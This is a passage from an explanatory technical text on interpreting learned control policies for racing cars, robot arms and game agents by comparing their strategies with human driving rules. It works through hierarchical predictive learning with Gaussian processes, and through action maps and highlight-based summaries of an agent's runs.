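# Interpreting Learned Control Policies by Comparing Them with Human Strategies

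## Learned controllers and the idea of comparing them with human strategies

A learned controller is a program that runs a machine using a rule that a computer fitted to data or found by trial and error. Engineers have built such controllers for model racing cars, robot arms and drones. The rule is usually a neural network, and even a small network has so many adjustable numbers that nobody can tell by reading them what the machine will do. An examiner can instead study the controller's behaviour, by drawing the strategy it follows and comparing it with the strategy a knowledgeable person would use for the same task. In *Data-Driven Strategies for Hierarchical Predictive Control in Unknown Environments*, Vallon and Borrelli (2021) claimed that this comparison shows whether what the controller has learned is logical, whether it needs more training data, and where a failure began.

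### A car on a track

A car that has to get round a track quickly without leaving it illustrates the basic terms. The *state* is the situation at one moment: the car's position, speed and heading, and how the track bends ahead. An *action* is what the driver does next, here a steering angle and a change of speed. A *policy* is the rule that turns a state into an action. Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, writes it $\pi(s) = a$ when each state leads to a single action, and $\pi(a|s)$ when the policy gives every possible action a probability. A *rollout* is one recorded run from a starting state, such as a full lap or the part of a lap completed before a crash. The *reward* is a number that the trainers assign to each step to mark how well it went.

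Czechmanowski, Węgrzynowski and colleagues (2025), in *On learning racing policies with reinforcement learning*, trained a policy for a real model car on an L-shaped track 17 metres long and one metre wide. Their policy receives the car's forward and sideways speed, its rate of turn, its angle to the track, its distance from the centre line, the present steering and wheel speed, and the curvature and width of the track at points 30 centimetres apart ahead of the car. (Strictly, such a list is an *observation*, since it may leave out part of the state.) At each step the reward is

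$$r_t = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{if the car has left the track} \\ p_t - p_{t-1} & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

where $p_t$ is the car's progress along the centre line. Nothing in the formula mentions braking points or the inside of a bend. If the policy cuts corners, it does so because cutting corners turned out to earn more progress.

A *strategy* is coarser than a policy's individual actions. It describes the policy's overall approach to each kind of situation. For example, a car may start wide before a bend, touch the inside halfway round, and run wide again on the way out. Drivers call this path the racing line. According to *(hu)Man vs. Machine* (2026), many teams in a British student competition for driverless cars instead follow the centre line, because it is simple and because hitting a cone adds time and leaving the track voids the run. The racing line could cut the lap time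 by about 9.8 percent, or two seconds on the circuit studied there. Both strategies are sensible, and the better choice depends on how concerned a team is about hitting cones.

The *human strategy* in the comparison is the one a knowledgeable person would state for the task, written down so that someone can check it. Vallon and Borrelli take theirs from online racing schools, which tell beginners where to brake, turn in and aim when leaving a corner. A recording of a person doing the task is different because it can include features that no expert would recommend. *RoboEval* (Wang, Ung and colleagues, 2025) compared robot-arm policies with people who operated the same arms by remote control. In 26 of 48 comparisons, the policies moved the gripper with less jerk than the people did. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the remote control, which breaks human movement into small corrections,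 rather than to better control by the policies.

### How controllers learn and plan

A policy can learn from demonstrations. In *End2Race*, Qiao, Li and colleagues (2025) had a planning program with a map of the track drive a car through 720 simulated eight-second scenes, coming up behind a slower car in each. They discarded the 77 scenes that ended in a collision and used the rest to train a network of 850,556 adjustable numbers. The network learned to reproduce the planner's speed and steering at each instant from a laser scan of the surroundings and the car's own speed. Training reduces the squared difference between the network's commands and the planner's, a measure that does not include the planner's goals.

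The other route is reinforcement learning, in which the policy learns by trial and error without a demonstrator. Czechmanowski and colleagues ran 400 simulated cars at once for a total of 120 million steps, and the training procedure shifted the policy towards actions that led to more reward. Each step of delay, a twentieth of a second, multiplies the value of a reward by 0.99, so a metre gained five seconds from now is worth about 37 percent of a metre gained immediately. The two routes combine well. Qiao and colleagues began with demonstrations and then improved the same network by trial and error.

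*Model predictive control* (MPC) uses equations for how the car moves to plan its actions, without a learned policy. The controller plans a short way ahead, applies only the first action of the plan, checks where the car now is, and plans again. The version that Czechmanowski and colleagues built for comparison plans 2.67 seconds ahead, a little under half a lap of their track. Such a controller can take the next bend very well and still be badly placed for the one after, if that one lies beyond its planning horizon.

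A *hierarchical controller* splits control between two levels. The high level chooses an intermediate target, or *subgoal*, such as a position near the inside of the track two seconds from now, and the low level computes the steering and speed needed to reach it. The levels can be of different types. In Vallon and Borrelli's controller, the high level is learned and the low level is MPC. *Collision Avoidance in Tightly-Constrained Environments without Coordination* (2020) describes a similar division for a car among other moving vehicles. In reinforcement learning, both levels are often learned policies. Saulières counts 20 works on hierarchical policies that are relevant to explanation, and notes that researchers first developed the approach to improve performance rather than to explain policies.

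### What a success rate leaves out

The usual way to judge a controller is to count laps finished, tasks completed or seconds taken. These measures are necessary, but they do not show what the controller is doing. *Pushing the Performance Limits in Autonomous Racing* (2026) reports that a human driver and a driverless system posted similar first-lap times in a student racing car. The human had misjudged the grip and skidded, while the driverless system had followed the centre line. The first-lap times did not indicate how the two would differ later. By about the third lap the human had reached a best time, while the driverless system improved slowly and was still roughly three seconds behind on the last lap.

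With learned policies the difference can be more serious. Qiao and colleagues trained a policy on demonstrations from a planner, and on an empty track it lapped in 62.7 seconds, close to the planner's 63.2. But with a slower car in the way, it passed in only 62.8 percent of scenes, compared with 86.1 percent for the planner, and avoided collisions in 82.8 percent, compared with 89.3 percent. Qiao and colleagues attribute this to the demonstrations staying close to the planner's own path, which left the network with no examples of how to recover when an encounter pushed it off that path.

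Czechmanowski and colleagues trained one policy to command wheel speed directly and another to command changes in wheel speed. The two performed about equally well in simulation, but on the real track the policy that commanded wheel speed directly often ran more than 20 centimetres over the boundary and could not complete ten laps without a crash.

Overall success rates also hide differences in how robot-arm policies fail. In *LIBERO-MAX* (2026), two policies succeeded on 80.3 and 79.7 percent of the same 8,000 cases. Each failed roughly 1,600 times, but those failures could overlap almost completely or not at all, and only a case-by-case comparison can show how much they do. Partial credit can also hide differences between failures. *SPECOLA* (2026) re-examined a bowl-stacking benchmark that had given all six failures of one policy the same score of 15, although four of them missed two of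 the task's requirements together and the other two did not. *WorldFailBench* (2026), which tests learned simulators as substitutes for real trials, found that the simulator whose success rates correlated best with the real ones (0.597) did worse on the frequency of planning failures (0.456) and execution failures (0.348).

Measuring more than success rates helps to distinguish policies. Wang and colleagues had two policies pack a box, with success rates of 0.54 and 0.48, a gap well within the margin of error. The second policy moved the grippers 1.7 metres, compared with 4.6 for the first, and with a quarter of the jerk. These numbers separate the two policies, but they describe only motion. A long path may come from a cautious strategy carried out well or a direct one carried out badly, and anyone repairing the controller needs to know which.

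Plotting a policy's lap against a human's can show where and how the policy gains time, which the lap times alone cannot. Czechmanowski and colleagues overlaid their policy's fastest clean lap on that of a human expert who had come fifth in the Polish indoor championship for model cars. The policy was 0.286 seconds faster. It took a tighter arc over the first five metres, which gained it no time there but put it in a better position for the next six. Over those six metres it gained about 0.14 seconds from that position while driving at the same speed as the human, and it gained most of the rest by carrying more speed into the last corner. A racing instructor would recognise the strategy of giving up an immediate gain for a better position later.

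### The claim and its three questions

In discussing interpretation, Vallon and Borrelli write that if the designer expresses the strategy in quantities that people understand, anyone can easily tell whether the controller needs more data and whether "the strategy mapping is logical" by comparing the plotted strategy with human intuition. They add that this analysis is especially useful for locating a failure within the control framework. Their claim combines three questions that call for different evidence.

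1. Is the mapping sensible? On the track: does the car head for the inside of a bend when a bend is coming, and for the outside when a driver would? Evidence here has to show that a strategy which looks right goes with a controller that works, and one which looks wrong with a controller that does not.
2. Does the controller need more data? Suppose the drawn strategy is sound on gentle curves and wanders on hairpins. The training tracks may have contained no hairpins, or the controller may not look far enough ahead, in which case more hairpins will change little. To tell these apart, someone has to add the data and see.
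3. Which part failed? The car hits the outer wall. Either the high level chose a bad subgoal or the low level missed a good one. A fair test needs failures whose origin is already known.

Vallon and Borrelli assert these benefits but do not test them. Their experiments, with a simulated robot arm, a model racing car and a computer game, measure how well the controller performs. They also look at pictures of its strategy, and remark that the arm has learned to move along the insides of curves and that the car has learned several of the racing-school rules. These are informal readings by the people who built the system, and the plots for the car compare its path with a computed fastest path.

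Vallon and Borrelli come closest to a diagnosis on two long straights, where the car strayed from the fastest path. They suspected that the controller did not look far enough ahead to take in the shape of the next bend, which determines the best line along a straight. This explanation is plausible and is the sort of insight the claim leads us to expect, but they did not test it by extending the look-ahead distance.

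The claim was also a late addition. *Data-Driven Hierarchical Predictive Learning in Unknown Environments* (Vallon and Borrelli, 2020), a conference paper, already has the racing-school example and the drawings of where the system is heading, and it calls the learned strategies interpretable, but it does not discuss training data or locating failures. The claim appeared a year later without new experiments on either point, so the evidence for it has to come from other people's work.

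### Two neighbouring aims

Saulières separates methods that depend on a particular type of policy from methods that treat the controller as a closed box and explain it from its observed behaviour. Comparing a controller's strategies with human ones is a closed-box method, though it is easily confused with research that tries to read a network's internal workings. It can establish that a car moves to the outside before every left-hand bend, but not which part of the network produces the movement or which cue in the input triggers it. Its advantage is that it applies equally to a neural network, a planner and a mixture of the two.

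The purpose of the comparison is not to make a controller imitate people. Imitation is a training method, and the policy that Qiao and colleagues trained from demonstrations shows that a controller can imitate human actions well and still drive badly. A controller can also come to resemble human drivers without copying them. After training by trial and error, the same network braked sharply just before corners and ran wide on the way out, as motorsport manuals advise, though its reward covered only progress and collisions. In *Vision based driving agent for race car simulation environments* (2025), an agent's control traces came to look almost identical to those of professional drivers, and race engineers and professional drivers supported that impression in interviews. Only the steering trace clearly differed, possibly because the agent had no direct information about when its wheels were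 locking. Such a difference is a reason to look closer, but it is not necessarily a fault. The model car that beat the Polish expert would have been slower if its makers had trained it to remove its differences from human driving.

### The order of work

Vallon and Borrelli's controller is the natural place to begin because its strategy can be drawn directly. For most controllers, the examiner first has to recover a strategy from rollouts. The examiner then writes down the human strategy precisely enough to check and measures how closely the controller follows it. Whether more data would help and which level of a hierarchical controller failed are questions worth asking only after this comparison. The answers remain open to doubt because a controller can agree with the human strategy for a bad reason or depart from it for a good one, and because people may misread the drawings.

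## A controller whose strategy can be drawn directly

In Vallon and Borrelli's *hierarchical predictive learning* (HPL), the high level chooses regions, rather than single points, as subgoals. An examiner can plot these regions on a map of the track and see the strategy in the form the low level receives.

### The racing driver's rules

The method is based on how people explain tasks to each other. Someone who has learned to race on one track can race on another without starting again, because they have learned rules for taking bends rather than a list of steering angles.

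Driver61's *How to Drive the Perfect Racing Line*, the racing-school lesson that Vallon and Borrelli cite, marks four points in a corner. The driver brakes hard from the *braking point*, starts to steer at the *turn-in point*, touches the inside of the bend at the *apex*, and lets the car run back to the outside edge by the *exit point*. The shallowest arc, which Driver61 calls the geometric line, has its apex in the middle of the bend and allows a constant speed. It is the fastest path only when nothing comes before or after the bend. If a straight follows, a later turn-in and a later apex are better, because the car loses a few miles per hour over perhaps 100 metres of corner entry but gains a few over perhaps 500 metres of straight. Motorsport UK's *Perfecting Your Racing Line* (2023) presents the same lesson, so this is standard teaching. It is not independent confirmation, because the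 page names Scott Mansell, the racing driver who founded Driver61.

Vallon and Borrelli drew three principles from rules of this kind:

1. A strategy depends on a forecast of the local environment, such as how sharply the next stretch of track bends.
2. A strategy uses only a few of the quantities that describe the machine. "Cut to the inside at the apex" is about the car's distance from the centre line, and it leaves speed and steering to the driver.
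3. A strategy provides regions to aim for. It does not prescribe an exact path.

The principle that strategies are local fits the racing schools' advice least well. According to Driver61, the right line depends on the corner, the length of the straight after it, and the kind of car. A car with a top speed of 150 mph can gain 110 mph after a 40 mph hairpin but only 50 mph after a 100 mph bend, so a good exit matters much more in the hairpin. Virtual Racing School's *The optimal racing line* likewise teaches drivers to favour the entrance or the exit of a corner depending on what comes before and after it. The first corner of the Nürburgring Grand Prix circuit calls for an early apex because a slow corner follows, while the last corner at Road America calls for a late apex because it leads onto a straight.

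In the doctoral dissertation *Data-Driven Methods for Safe Task Transfer Learning with Model Predictive Control*, Vallon (2021) argues that the track's curvature a mile away hardly affects where the apex of the next bend lies. That is reasonable, but a strategy can be local in this sense only if the controller's forecast extends far enough to include what follows the bend. In Driver61's example, the forecast would need to cover half a kilometre of straight.

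The idea that a strategy needs only a few quantities is also a simplification. Driver61 sums up its lesson in six steps. Two are about the brake and the accelerator, and one is about where the driver should look. Distance from the centre line captures much of the other three, but a student who learned only that would not drive a fast lap.

### Choosing the strategy states

The designer first chooses the *strategy states*, the few quantities in which the controller will express its strategy. The full state of Vallon and Borrelli's model car has six numbers: forward speed, sideways speed, rate of turn, angle to the track, distance along the centre line and distance from it. For the strategy they used only two quantities, $\Delta s$, the distance the car covers along the centre line in two seconds, and $e_y$, its distance to one side of that line. They write the strategy state as $\tilde{x}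 = g(x)$, where $x$ is the full state and $g$ is the calculation the designer chooses.

They recommend starting with every available quantity and trimming the list as far as possible. The remaining quantities should describe both progress toward the goal and safety. For the car, $\Delta s$ shows how fast it is getting round and $e_y$ shows how close it is to the edge. The controller must also be able to predict each quantity from the forecast. The rate of turn is a poor candidate because the curvature of the road ahead predicts where a car will be in two seconds better than it predicts how fast the car will be rotating. A short list also helps the strategy carry over to new places.

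Vallon and Borrelli suggest that designers who have no useful intuition could choose the quantities using statistical methods such as principal component analysis, which finds the combinations of variables that vary most in the data. In their own examples, they relied on human judgement.

The designer also sets two horizons. The forecast covers the next $N$ steps, and the target lies $T$ steps ahead. Vallon and Borrelli advise making $N$ larger than $T$. If the two were equal, the controller might aim for a spot that looked ideal but lay just before a hairpin it could not yet see. (Vallon's dissertation swaps the two letters.)

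### Learning from stored runs

The high level learns from recordings of earlier tasks. Each moment $k$ in a recording supplies a training pair:

$$z_k = [x_k, \theta_k, \theta_{k+1}, \ldots, \theta_{k+N}], \qquad y_k = \tilde{x}_{k+T}.$$

The input $z_k$ combines the machine's state with the forecast, where each $\theta$ describes the surroundings at one point ahead. For the car, the $\theta$ values are the curvature of the track at regular distances along the centre line. The output $y_k$ is the strategy state the machine reached $T$ steps later. In one pair, for example, a car might enter a left-hand bend at six metres per second and, two seconds later, be 11 metres further on and 30 centimetres left of centre. The last $T$ steps of a recording produce no pairs because the recording ends before their outcomes occur.

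No human drove or operated the machines in these recordings. For each of the arm's training tasks, a controller that improves with repetition made one slow, safe run and then five more, and Vallon and Borrelli kept the last. For the car, they computed the fastest possible lap of each training track. The high level is designed only to reproduce what happened in these runs, so recordings of cautious driving would produce a cautious strategy. As Vallon points out, the method assumes that the earlier runs were made with the same goal the designer has now.

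Racing schools teach the fastest way round a corner, and the computed laps used for training are the fastest way round whole tracks. A high level that reproduces its training data well will therefore appear to follow the rules human drivers are taught. The resemblance is more informative on a new track, where the high level has to apply what it learned to bends that were not in its training data.

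### Predicting with a Gaussian process

Vallon and Borrelli use a *Gaussian process* to make predictions from the training pairs. It compares a new situation with every stored one and combines the stored outcomes, giving the most weight to those from the most similar situations. It returns a prediction and a standard deviation, which measures how uncertain the prediction is. Each Gaussian process predicts one number, so the car needs two processes, one for $\Delta s$ and one for $e_y$.

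A function called the *kernel* measures similarity. Vallon and Borrelli use

$$k(z, z') = \sigma_f^2 \exp\left(-\frac{1}{2}\sum_m \frac{(z(m) - z'(m))^2}{\sigma_m^2}\right),$$

where $z(m)$ is the $m$-th number in the description of a situation. Each $\sigma_m$ is a *length scale*, which sets how far that number can change before two situations stop counting as similar. The constant $\sigma_f$ sets the overall size of the variation. The training software chooses all these values to fit the recordings. A very large length scale means that the corresponding input hardly affects the prediction, so an examiner can use the length scales as a rough guide to which parts of the forecast matter, after allowing for the units and typical range of each input.

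The prediction for a new situation $z$ then has mean and variance

$$\mu(z) = \mathbf{k}(z)^\top (K + \sigma_n^2 I)^{-1}\mathbf{y},$$

$$\sigma^2(z) = k(z,z) - \mathbf{k}(z)^\top (K + \sigma_n^2 I)^{-1}\mathbf{k}(z).$$

Here $\mathbf{y}$ lists the stored outcomes, $\mathbf{k}(z)$ lists the similarity of $z$ to each stored situation, and $K$ is a table of the similarities among the stored situations. The term $\sigma_n^2 I$ allows for noise in the recordings. Vallon includes it in the dissertation's general formulas, while Vallon and Borrelli leave it out.

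To see how the formulas behave, suppose there is only one stored pair and no noise, and that in the stored situation the car ended up 30 centimetres to the left of the centre line. For the same situation, the mean is 30 centimetres and the standard deviation is zero. If one input differs by a single length scale, the mean falls to about 18 centimetres and the standard deviation rises to about 80 percent of $\sigma_f$. At three length scales, the mean is practically zero and the standard deviation practically $\sigma_f$, as if the stored pair did not exist.

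In an unfamiliar situation, these formulas predict a distance of about zero from the centre line, which puts the target in the middle of the track. On a plot, this looks the same as a learned preference for the middle unless the plot also shows the uncertainty.

The method's drawback is its training time, which grows with the cube of the number of pairs, so twice as much data takes about eight times as long. Vallon and Borrelli needed 494 seconds to train the car's two Gaussian processes on a 2017 laptop, although each evaluation took only about 0.004 seconds.

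### From a prediction to a region

The high level turns each prediction into a range by going a chosen number of standard deviations, $\eta$, to either side of the mean:

$$\tilde{\mathcal{X}}_{k+T}(i) = [\mu^i(z_k) - \eta\sigma^i(z_k),\ \mu^i(z_k) + \eta\sigma^i(z_k)].$$

The ranges for all the strategy states together form the *strategy set*. Suppose the car's predicted position is 12 metres ahead and 25 centimetres towards the inside, with standard deviations of half a metre and five centimetres. With $\eta = 2$, the strategy set runs from 11 to 13 metres ahead and from 15 to 35 centimetres towards the inside. On a map this is a small rectangle, bent to follow the track. Its size depends on the designer's choice of $\eta$ as well as on the data, so two plots are comparable only if they use the same $\eta$.

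A rectangle can represent only simple strategies. Because a separate Gaussian process predicts each quantity, the strategy set cannot represent a rule such as "stay close to the inside if you are fast, and further out if you are slow". It also cannot represent two alternatives. If half the recorded runs passed an obstacle on the left and half on the right, the mean would lie between the two paths, at the obstacle.

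The high level discards a strategy set when its standard deviations exceed a threshold, $d_{\text{thresh}}$. Vallon and Borrelli expect this to happen in two cases: when the training runs contained no similar forecast, and when similar forecasts led to different strategies. The formulas support the first expectation, but the second is more doubtful, which matters to anyone who uses the uncertainty to decide whether to collect more data.

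Vallon and Borrelli's printed algorithm reverses the test described in their explanation, so anyone programming the method should follow the explanation on this point. Algorithm 1 empties the target set when the uncertainty is *below* the threshold. A controller built that way would discard its most reliable targets and keep the most uncertain ones, and a plot of its strategy would be blank wherever it had learned most. The 2020 conference paper already contains the error, and Vallon's dissertation, completed in autumn 2021, repeats it.

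### Making the region safe

A strategy set leaves most of the machine's state open. A car could be in the right patch of track while pointing at the wall at ten metres per second. The controller therefore converts the strategy set into a *target set* that covers the full state, a step Vallon and Borrelli call lifting:

$$\mathcal{X}_{k+T} = \mathcal{X}_E \cap \{x : g(x) \in \tilde{\mathcal{X}}_{k+T}\},$$

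where $\cap$ keeps only the states that belong to both sets.

The symbol $\mathcal{X}_E$ stands for the *safe set*, the states from which a simple backup controller can keep the machine within its limits from then on. The car's backup controller follows the centre line at five metres per second, and the arm's follows the middle of the tube at half a metre per second. Vallon and Borrelli estimated the safe sets beforehand by simulating many possible states. Lifting keeps every safe state whose strategy states fall in the rectangle and removes the state in which the car is about to hit the wall.

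Designers who find this too cautious can relax it with a risk weight $\beta$ between 0 and 1. In Vallon and Borrelli's explanation, $\beta = 0$ means that every target must lie in the safe set, and $\beta = 1$ means that any state within the limits of the track will do. The formula that matches this explanation is

$$\mathcal{X}_{k+T} = \left[(1-\beta)\mathcal{X}_E + \beta\mathcal{X}(\Theta)\right] \cap \{x : g(x) \in \tilde{\mathcal{X}}_{k+T}\},$$

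where $\mathcal{X}(\Theta)$ is the set of states that the machine and its surroundings allow. The printed equation 23 has the two weights the other way round, and Vallon's dissertation again repeats the mistake. The experiments agree with the explanation, since it was the runs with $\beta = 1$ that broke the limits of the tube and the track.

### Reaching the region

The low level, a model predictive controller, keeps a list of the target sets from the last $T$ steps, one for each of the next $T$ moments, with gaps where the high level discarded a set. At each step it looks for the actions that minimise

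$$\sum_j \operatorname{dist}(x_{j|k}, \mathcal{X}_{k+j}),$$

where $x_{j|k}$ is the state the plan would reach $j$ steps from now, and the sum skips the gaps. The plan must respect the machine's equations of motion and its limits, and it must end inside a target set. The controller uses the furthest target set it can reach. If the newest one is empty or out of reach, it falls back on an earlier one and plans over a shorter distance. When no usable target set remains, the backup controller takes over until the high level produces one.

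Vallon and Borrelli prove that a machine which starts in the safe set never breaks its limits under this scheme. Every plan ends in the safe set, so if no new target arrives, the machine can follow the rest of its old plan and finish in a state the backup controller can handle. The proof assumes that the equations of motion are exact and that the safe set is safe, but it does not assume that the strategy is good. A high level that had learned a useless strategy could still get round the track safely, with the backup controller doing most of the driving, so the guarantee is not a substitute for inspecting the strategy.

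The low level's only task is to approach the targets, and the sum in its objective contains no reward for speed. If an HPL car cuts a corner quickly, it is most likely because the high level placed the targets there.

The controller has a weaker counterpart to the racing schools' advice about pedals. Vallon and Borrelli also let the high level predict *strategy inputs*, such as suitable accelerations on the way to the target, which they describe as guidelines for reaching it. The high level considers the standard deviations of these predictions when it decides whether to discard a target, but it doesn't use the predicted values themselves, and neither do the printed equations for the low level.

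### The robot arm

In the first experiment, a simulated robot arm had to move its tip through a tube as quickly as possible without touching the sides. Each tube had a constant width and was made of straight segments with different slopes. Vallon and Borrelli trained the high level on runs through 20 tubes and then tested it on a new one. The strategy states were the distance travelled along the tube and the distance from its middle.

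They drew the strategy more directly in this experiment than in any of the others. They plotted the current list of target sets on a map of the tube at several moments, together with the arm's planned path. From these plots, they concluded that the arm had learned to follow the insides of curves and to take the direct route between two curves that bend in opposite directions. A person drawing a path through the same tube with a pencil would do both.

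They also ran the new tube backwards, so the arm had to go down some slopes it had only gone up in training. It still followed the insides of curves and cut across consecutive corners. This is better evidence of a general strategy than another tube in the familiar direction would have been, because the arm could not repeat what it had done on those slopes before.

The HPL controller compares less well with the fastest run on time than on path. It took 8.8 seconds, compared with 12.8 for following the middle of the tube and 6.5 for the fastest run, which came from the controller that improves with repetition. HPL therefore closed about 63 percent of the gap between the slow method and the fast one, but it still took 35 percent longer than the fastest run. Vallon and Borrelli describe the HPL run as very close to the fastest, which may be true of its shape. But the arm can move along nearly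 identical paths at very different speeds, so a drawing of a controller's path also needs to give some indication of timing.

The arm experiment is also weak evidence that a local forecast is enough. Vallon and Borrelli set the forecast to 10 and the target to 5, giving these values first without a unit and later in seconds. If the unit is seconds, the forecast was longer than the whole 8.8-second run, so it covered the entire tube from the start.

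### The racing car

The second experiment used a model of a small remote-control car on Formula 1 circuits at one-tenth scale, with a lane 80 centimetres wide. Vallon and Borrelli computed the fastest lap for ten circuits, trained the high level on seven and kept three for testing. Lap times on the test circuits were about 3 percent slower than the fastest possible:

| Test circuit | HPL lap (s) | Fastest lap (s) | Difference |
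|---|---|---|---|
| AE | 87.6 | 85.1 | 2.9% |
| BE | 92.3 | 89.3 | 3.4% |
| US | 85.6 | 83.3 | 2.8% |

For comparison, switching from the centre line to the racing line could save about 9.8 percent on the student circuit described earlier. The circuits and cars differ, so the comparison is only rough, but a gap of 3 percent suggests that the high level had learned most of what it could from the fastest laps. The result also holds on circuits with quite different sequences of bends.

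On all three test circuits, the high level predicted the car's progress along the track better than its distance from the centre line. Vallon and Borrelli link the weaker distance predictions to the long straights mentioned earlier.

They repeated one test with a neural network in place of the Gaussian processes. Training took 15 seconds instead of 494, but the car lapped the AE circuit in 89.4 seconds instead of 87.6. The network also had more trouble with the distance from the centre line. The larger drawback for an examiner is that an ordinary neural network does not output a standard deviation. Without an added method for estimating uncertainty, the target region has no natural width, and the plot cannot show which targets are uncertain.

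### Which driving rules the plots support

The plots behind Vallon and Borrelli's remark that the car learned several racing-school rules do not contain the target regions. They contain the car's path and speed beside those of the fastest lap, so they record what the whole controller did. This is still useful evidence about the strategy, given that the low level has no reward for speed. But the plots support some rules much better than others:

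| Driving rule | Evidence in the car's plots |
|---|---|
| Slow down for bends and speed up on straights | Clear. The speed rises and falls in the same places as on the fastest lap. |
| Cut to the inside of a bend | Clear on all three test circuits, though with no measurement of where the apex falls. |
| Take the direct route between two bends | Visible in the path, with no count of how often it happens. |
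| Move to the outside before turning in | Vallon and Borrelli point to it in the path but do not measure it. |
| Brake and turn in at definite points | Indirect. The speed drops and the path bends, but nothing marks the two points. |
| Choose a later apex when a long straight follows | No test. This rule also depends on the part of the track where the car's position was least accurate. |

The rules with the clearest support are also the least specific to racing, since almost any competent driver slows down for bends. The late apex, which Driver61 presents as the difference between the geometric line and the ideal one, would be a more demanding test of whether the car had learned to race. One could mark the apex of the car's path in corners that lead onto straights of different lengths and check whether the apex comes later when the straight is longer.

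Using a computed lap as the standard for comparison also limits the racing plots. An expert who saw the plots without that lap might notice different things, or might struggle to tell whether a small departure from the expected line mattered.

### What the choice of strategy states leaves out

Unlike an explanation constructed afterwards, the plot of an HPL strategy cannot describe a strategy that the controller does not use, because it shows the regions that the low level is meant to reach. However, people have to decide beforehand what the strategy can be about. The car's high-level strategy can include a preference for the inside of the track, or for covering 12 metres in two seconds, but not one about the car's angle or how much it slides, because Vallon and Borrelli did not make these strategy states.

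Those quantities still affect the driving. The target set allows any angle, sideways speed and rate of turn that the backup controller could recover from. The plots of two cars' targets would be identical even if one car reached the inside of a bend with its wheels gripping and the other slid there. A racing instructor would regard these as different ways of taking the corner.

The forecast has similar gaps. The car's high level receives the track's curvature but no information about its surface. Driver61 warns that bumps, camber (the sideways slope of the road) and awkward kerbs make corners differ even when they have the same shape. If the car takes a bumpy bend exactly as it would a smooth one, the plotted line will look reasonable, and only someone who knows about the bump will see that it is wrong.

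The choice of quantities also makes agreement with human intuition more likely. Vallon and Borrelli began with the racing schools' rules, chose the quantities the schools use to state them, and then found some of the same rules in the car's path. The agreement is still informative, because the high level could have learned to run wide where it should have cut in, and the plot would have shown this. But a strategy expressed as distance from the centre line will always look like something a driving instructor might discuss. These plots would not show a useful technique that depended on sliding, or a bad habit of the same kind.

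Adding another strategy state is possible, but it changes the controller. The high level needs another Gaussian process, the target sets become narrower, and the low level must meet one more target. The new plot would then describe a controller that may drive differently from the original. An examiner would still need recordings of the original car's runs to find out how it slides through a bend.

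## Drawing the strategy of a controller that was not designed to show it

An ordinary trained network outputs only actions. The high level of Vallon and Borrelli's controller outputs regions that an examiner can plot, but the policy that Czechmanowski and colleagues trained for their model car maps measurements directly to steering and wheel speed. Its strategy is a pattern in what the car does, and the examiner has to choose a method to reveal it. Some methods require only recordings of the controller at work, while others require the network itself, so that the examiner can feed it invented inputs or read its internal activity.

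### Mapping actions over two variables

The simplest picture is a map of actions. The examiner picks two inputs, such as the car's distance from the centre line and its forward speed, and makes a grid with 100 values of each. For each of the 10,000 cells, the examiner runs the network once, with all the other inputs held fixed, and colours the cell by the resulting steering angle. When a left-hand bend lies ahead, the map might show steering left across most of the track's width and steering right in a strip along the inside edge. The border between the two regions shows roughly which position the policy steers towards. The examiner can redraw the map with the bend closer to see whether the border moves.

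Most of the problems come from the inputs held at fixed values. The racing policy also receives the curvature of the track at a series of points ahead. An L-shaped circuit consists largely of straights and tight corners, so setting every curvature to its average gives the network a long, gentle bend that exists nowhere on the circuit. Wheel speed is even easier to get wrong. If it stays at three metres per second while forward speed runs from zero to six, most of the map describes a car whose wheels are spinning or locked. The network returns a steering angle for these cases too, and the map's colours don't distinguish them from cases that occur on the track.

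It helps to take the fixed values from a single recorded moment and to vary closely linked inputs, such as wheel speed and forward speed, together. The examiner should also leave blank any part of the map that real rollouts did not visit. A safer but messier option is to drop the grid and plot only recorded states, each coloured by the action the policy took. The inputs that are not on the axes then differ from point to point, so the colours can mix. Where they do, one of those inputs probably matters.

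Sometimes an input left out of a map of the strategy can reverse the right action. In the Atari game Seaquest, surfacing refills the submarine's oxygen if a rescued diver is aboard, but loses a life if not. *Graying the black box* (Zahavy, Ben Zrihem and Mannor, 2016) points out that only a few pixels on the screen show whether there is a diver aboard. A map of the submarine's depth and oxygen would need one panel for surfacing with a diver and another for surfacing without one.

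Action maps suit policies with a few named inputs. They are of little use for a policy that works from camera images and so has thousands of inputs, or for a network with memory, whose action also depends on earlier inputs.

### Choosing which runs to watch

Watching rollouts avoids invented inputs, but there are usually far too many rollouts to watch, and most of their content is routine. A video of a driverless car on an empty motorway shows little about how it would behave when another car cuts in.

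The HIGHLIGHTS algorithm picks out moments at which the choice of action matters most. It uses the controller's own estimates of value. $Q(s,a)$ is the total future reward that the controller can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and follows its policy afterwards. The importance of a state is the gap between the best and worst actions:

$$I(s) = \max_a Q(s,a) - \min_a Q(s,a).$$

If every action in an empty corridor is worth between 48 and 50 points, the importance is 2. With a ghost next to the player, one action may be worth 50 points and another nothing, so the importance is 50.

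Huber, Weitz and colleagues had to change this score in *Local and Global Explanations of Agent Behavior* (2020) to apply it to agents that play Atari's Pacman. The game accepts nine actions, and some of them, such as "left" and "up-left", often do the same thing. Two of the three agents also had a clear bias against certain actions. An agent that rarely tries an action has little evidence about its value, so the lowest estimate may be arbitrary. Huber and colleagues therefore subtracted the second-highest value instead of the lowest.

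The revised score solves one problem, but an examiner using it can miss a moment when most actions are disastrous because two safe actions are interchangeable. If "left" is worth 50, "up-left" 49 and the other seven actions nothing, the original score is 50 and the revised score is 1. The examiner could merge equivalent actions before computing either score.

Huber and colleagues recorded 10,000 steps for each agent, ranked the states by importance, and chose the top five, skipping any that closely resembled one already chosen. They showed each state with the ten steps before and after it. At the speed of their videos, each summary lasted about 14 seconds, drawn from more than 20 minutes of play. Viewers judged the agents more accurately from these summaries than from random moments, but the clips show how an agent behaves when much is at stake rather than how it usually behaves.

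Relying on the controller's own estimates is a more serious weakness. If a policy has never learned that a situation is dangerous, it will assign similar values to all the actions there, and the algorithm will leave the situation out. The summary is therefore least dependable for hazards that training missed. Many controllers also lack these estimates. A policy trained only to copy demonstrations can work without them, and one that outputs a continuous steering angle has no short list of actions to compare.

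An examiner who has a particular behaviour in mind can search for situations that produce it. *RoCUS* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2020) describes a method for finding situations that are both likely to occur and likely to bring the behaviour out. In the paper's example, a driverless car meant for New York might swerve most violently for a farm animal at 60 miles per hour, but its makers would learn more from a smaller swerve at low speed when a pedestrian steps towards it.

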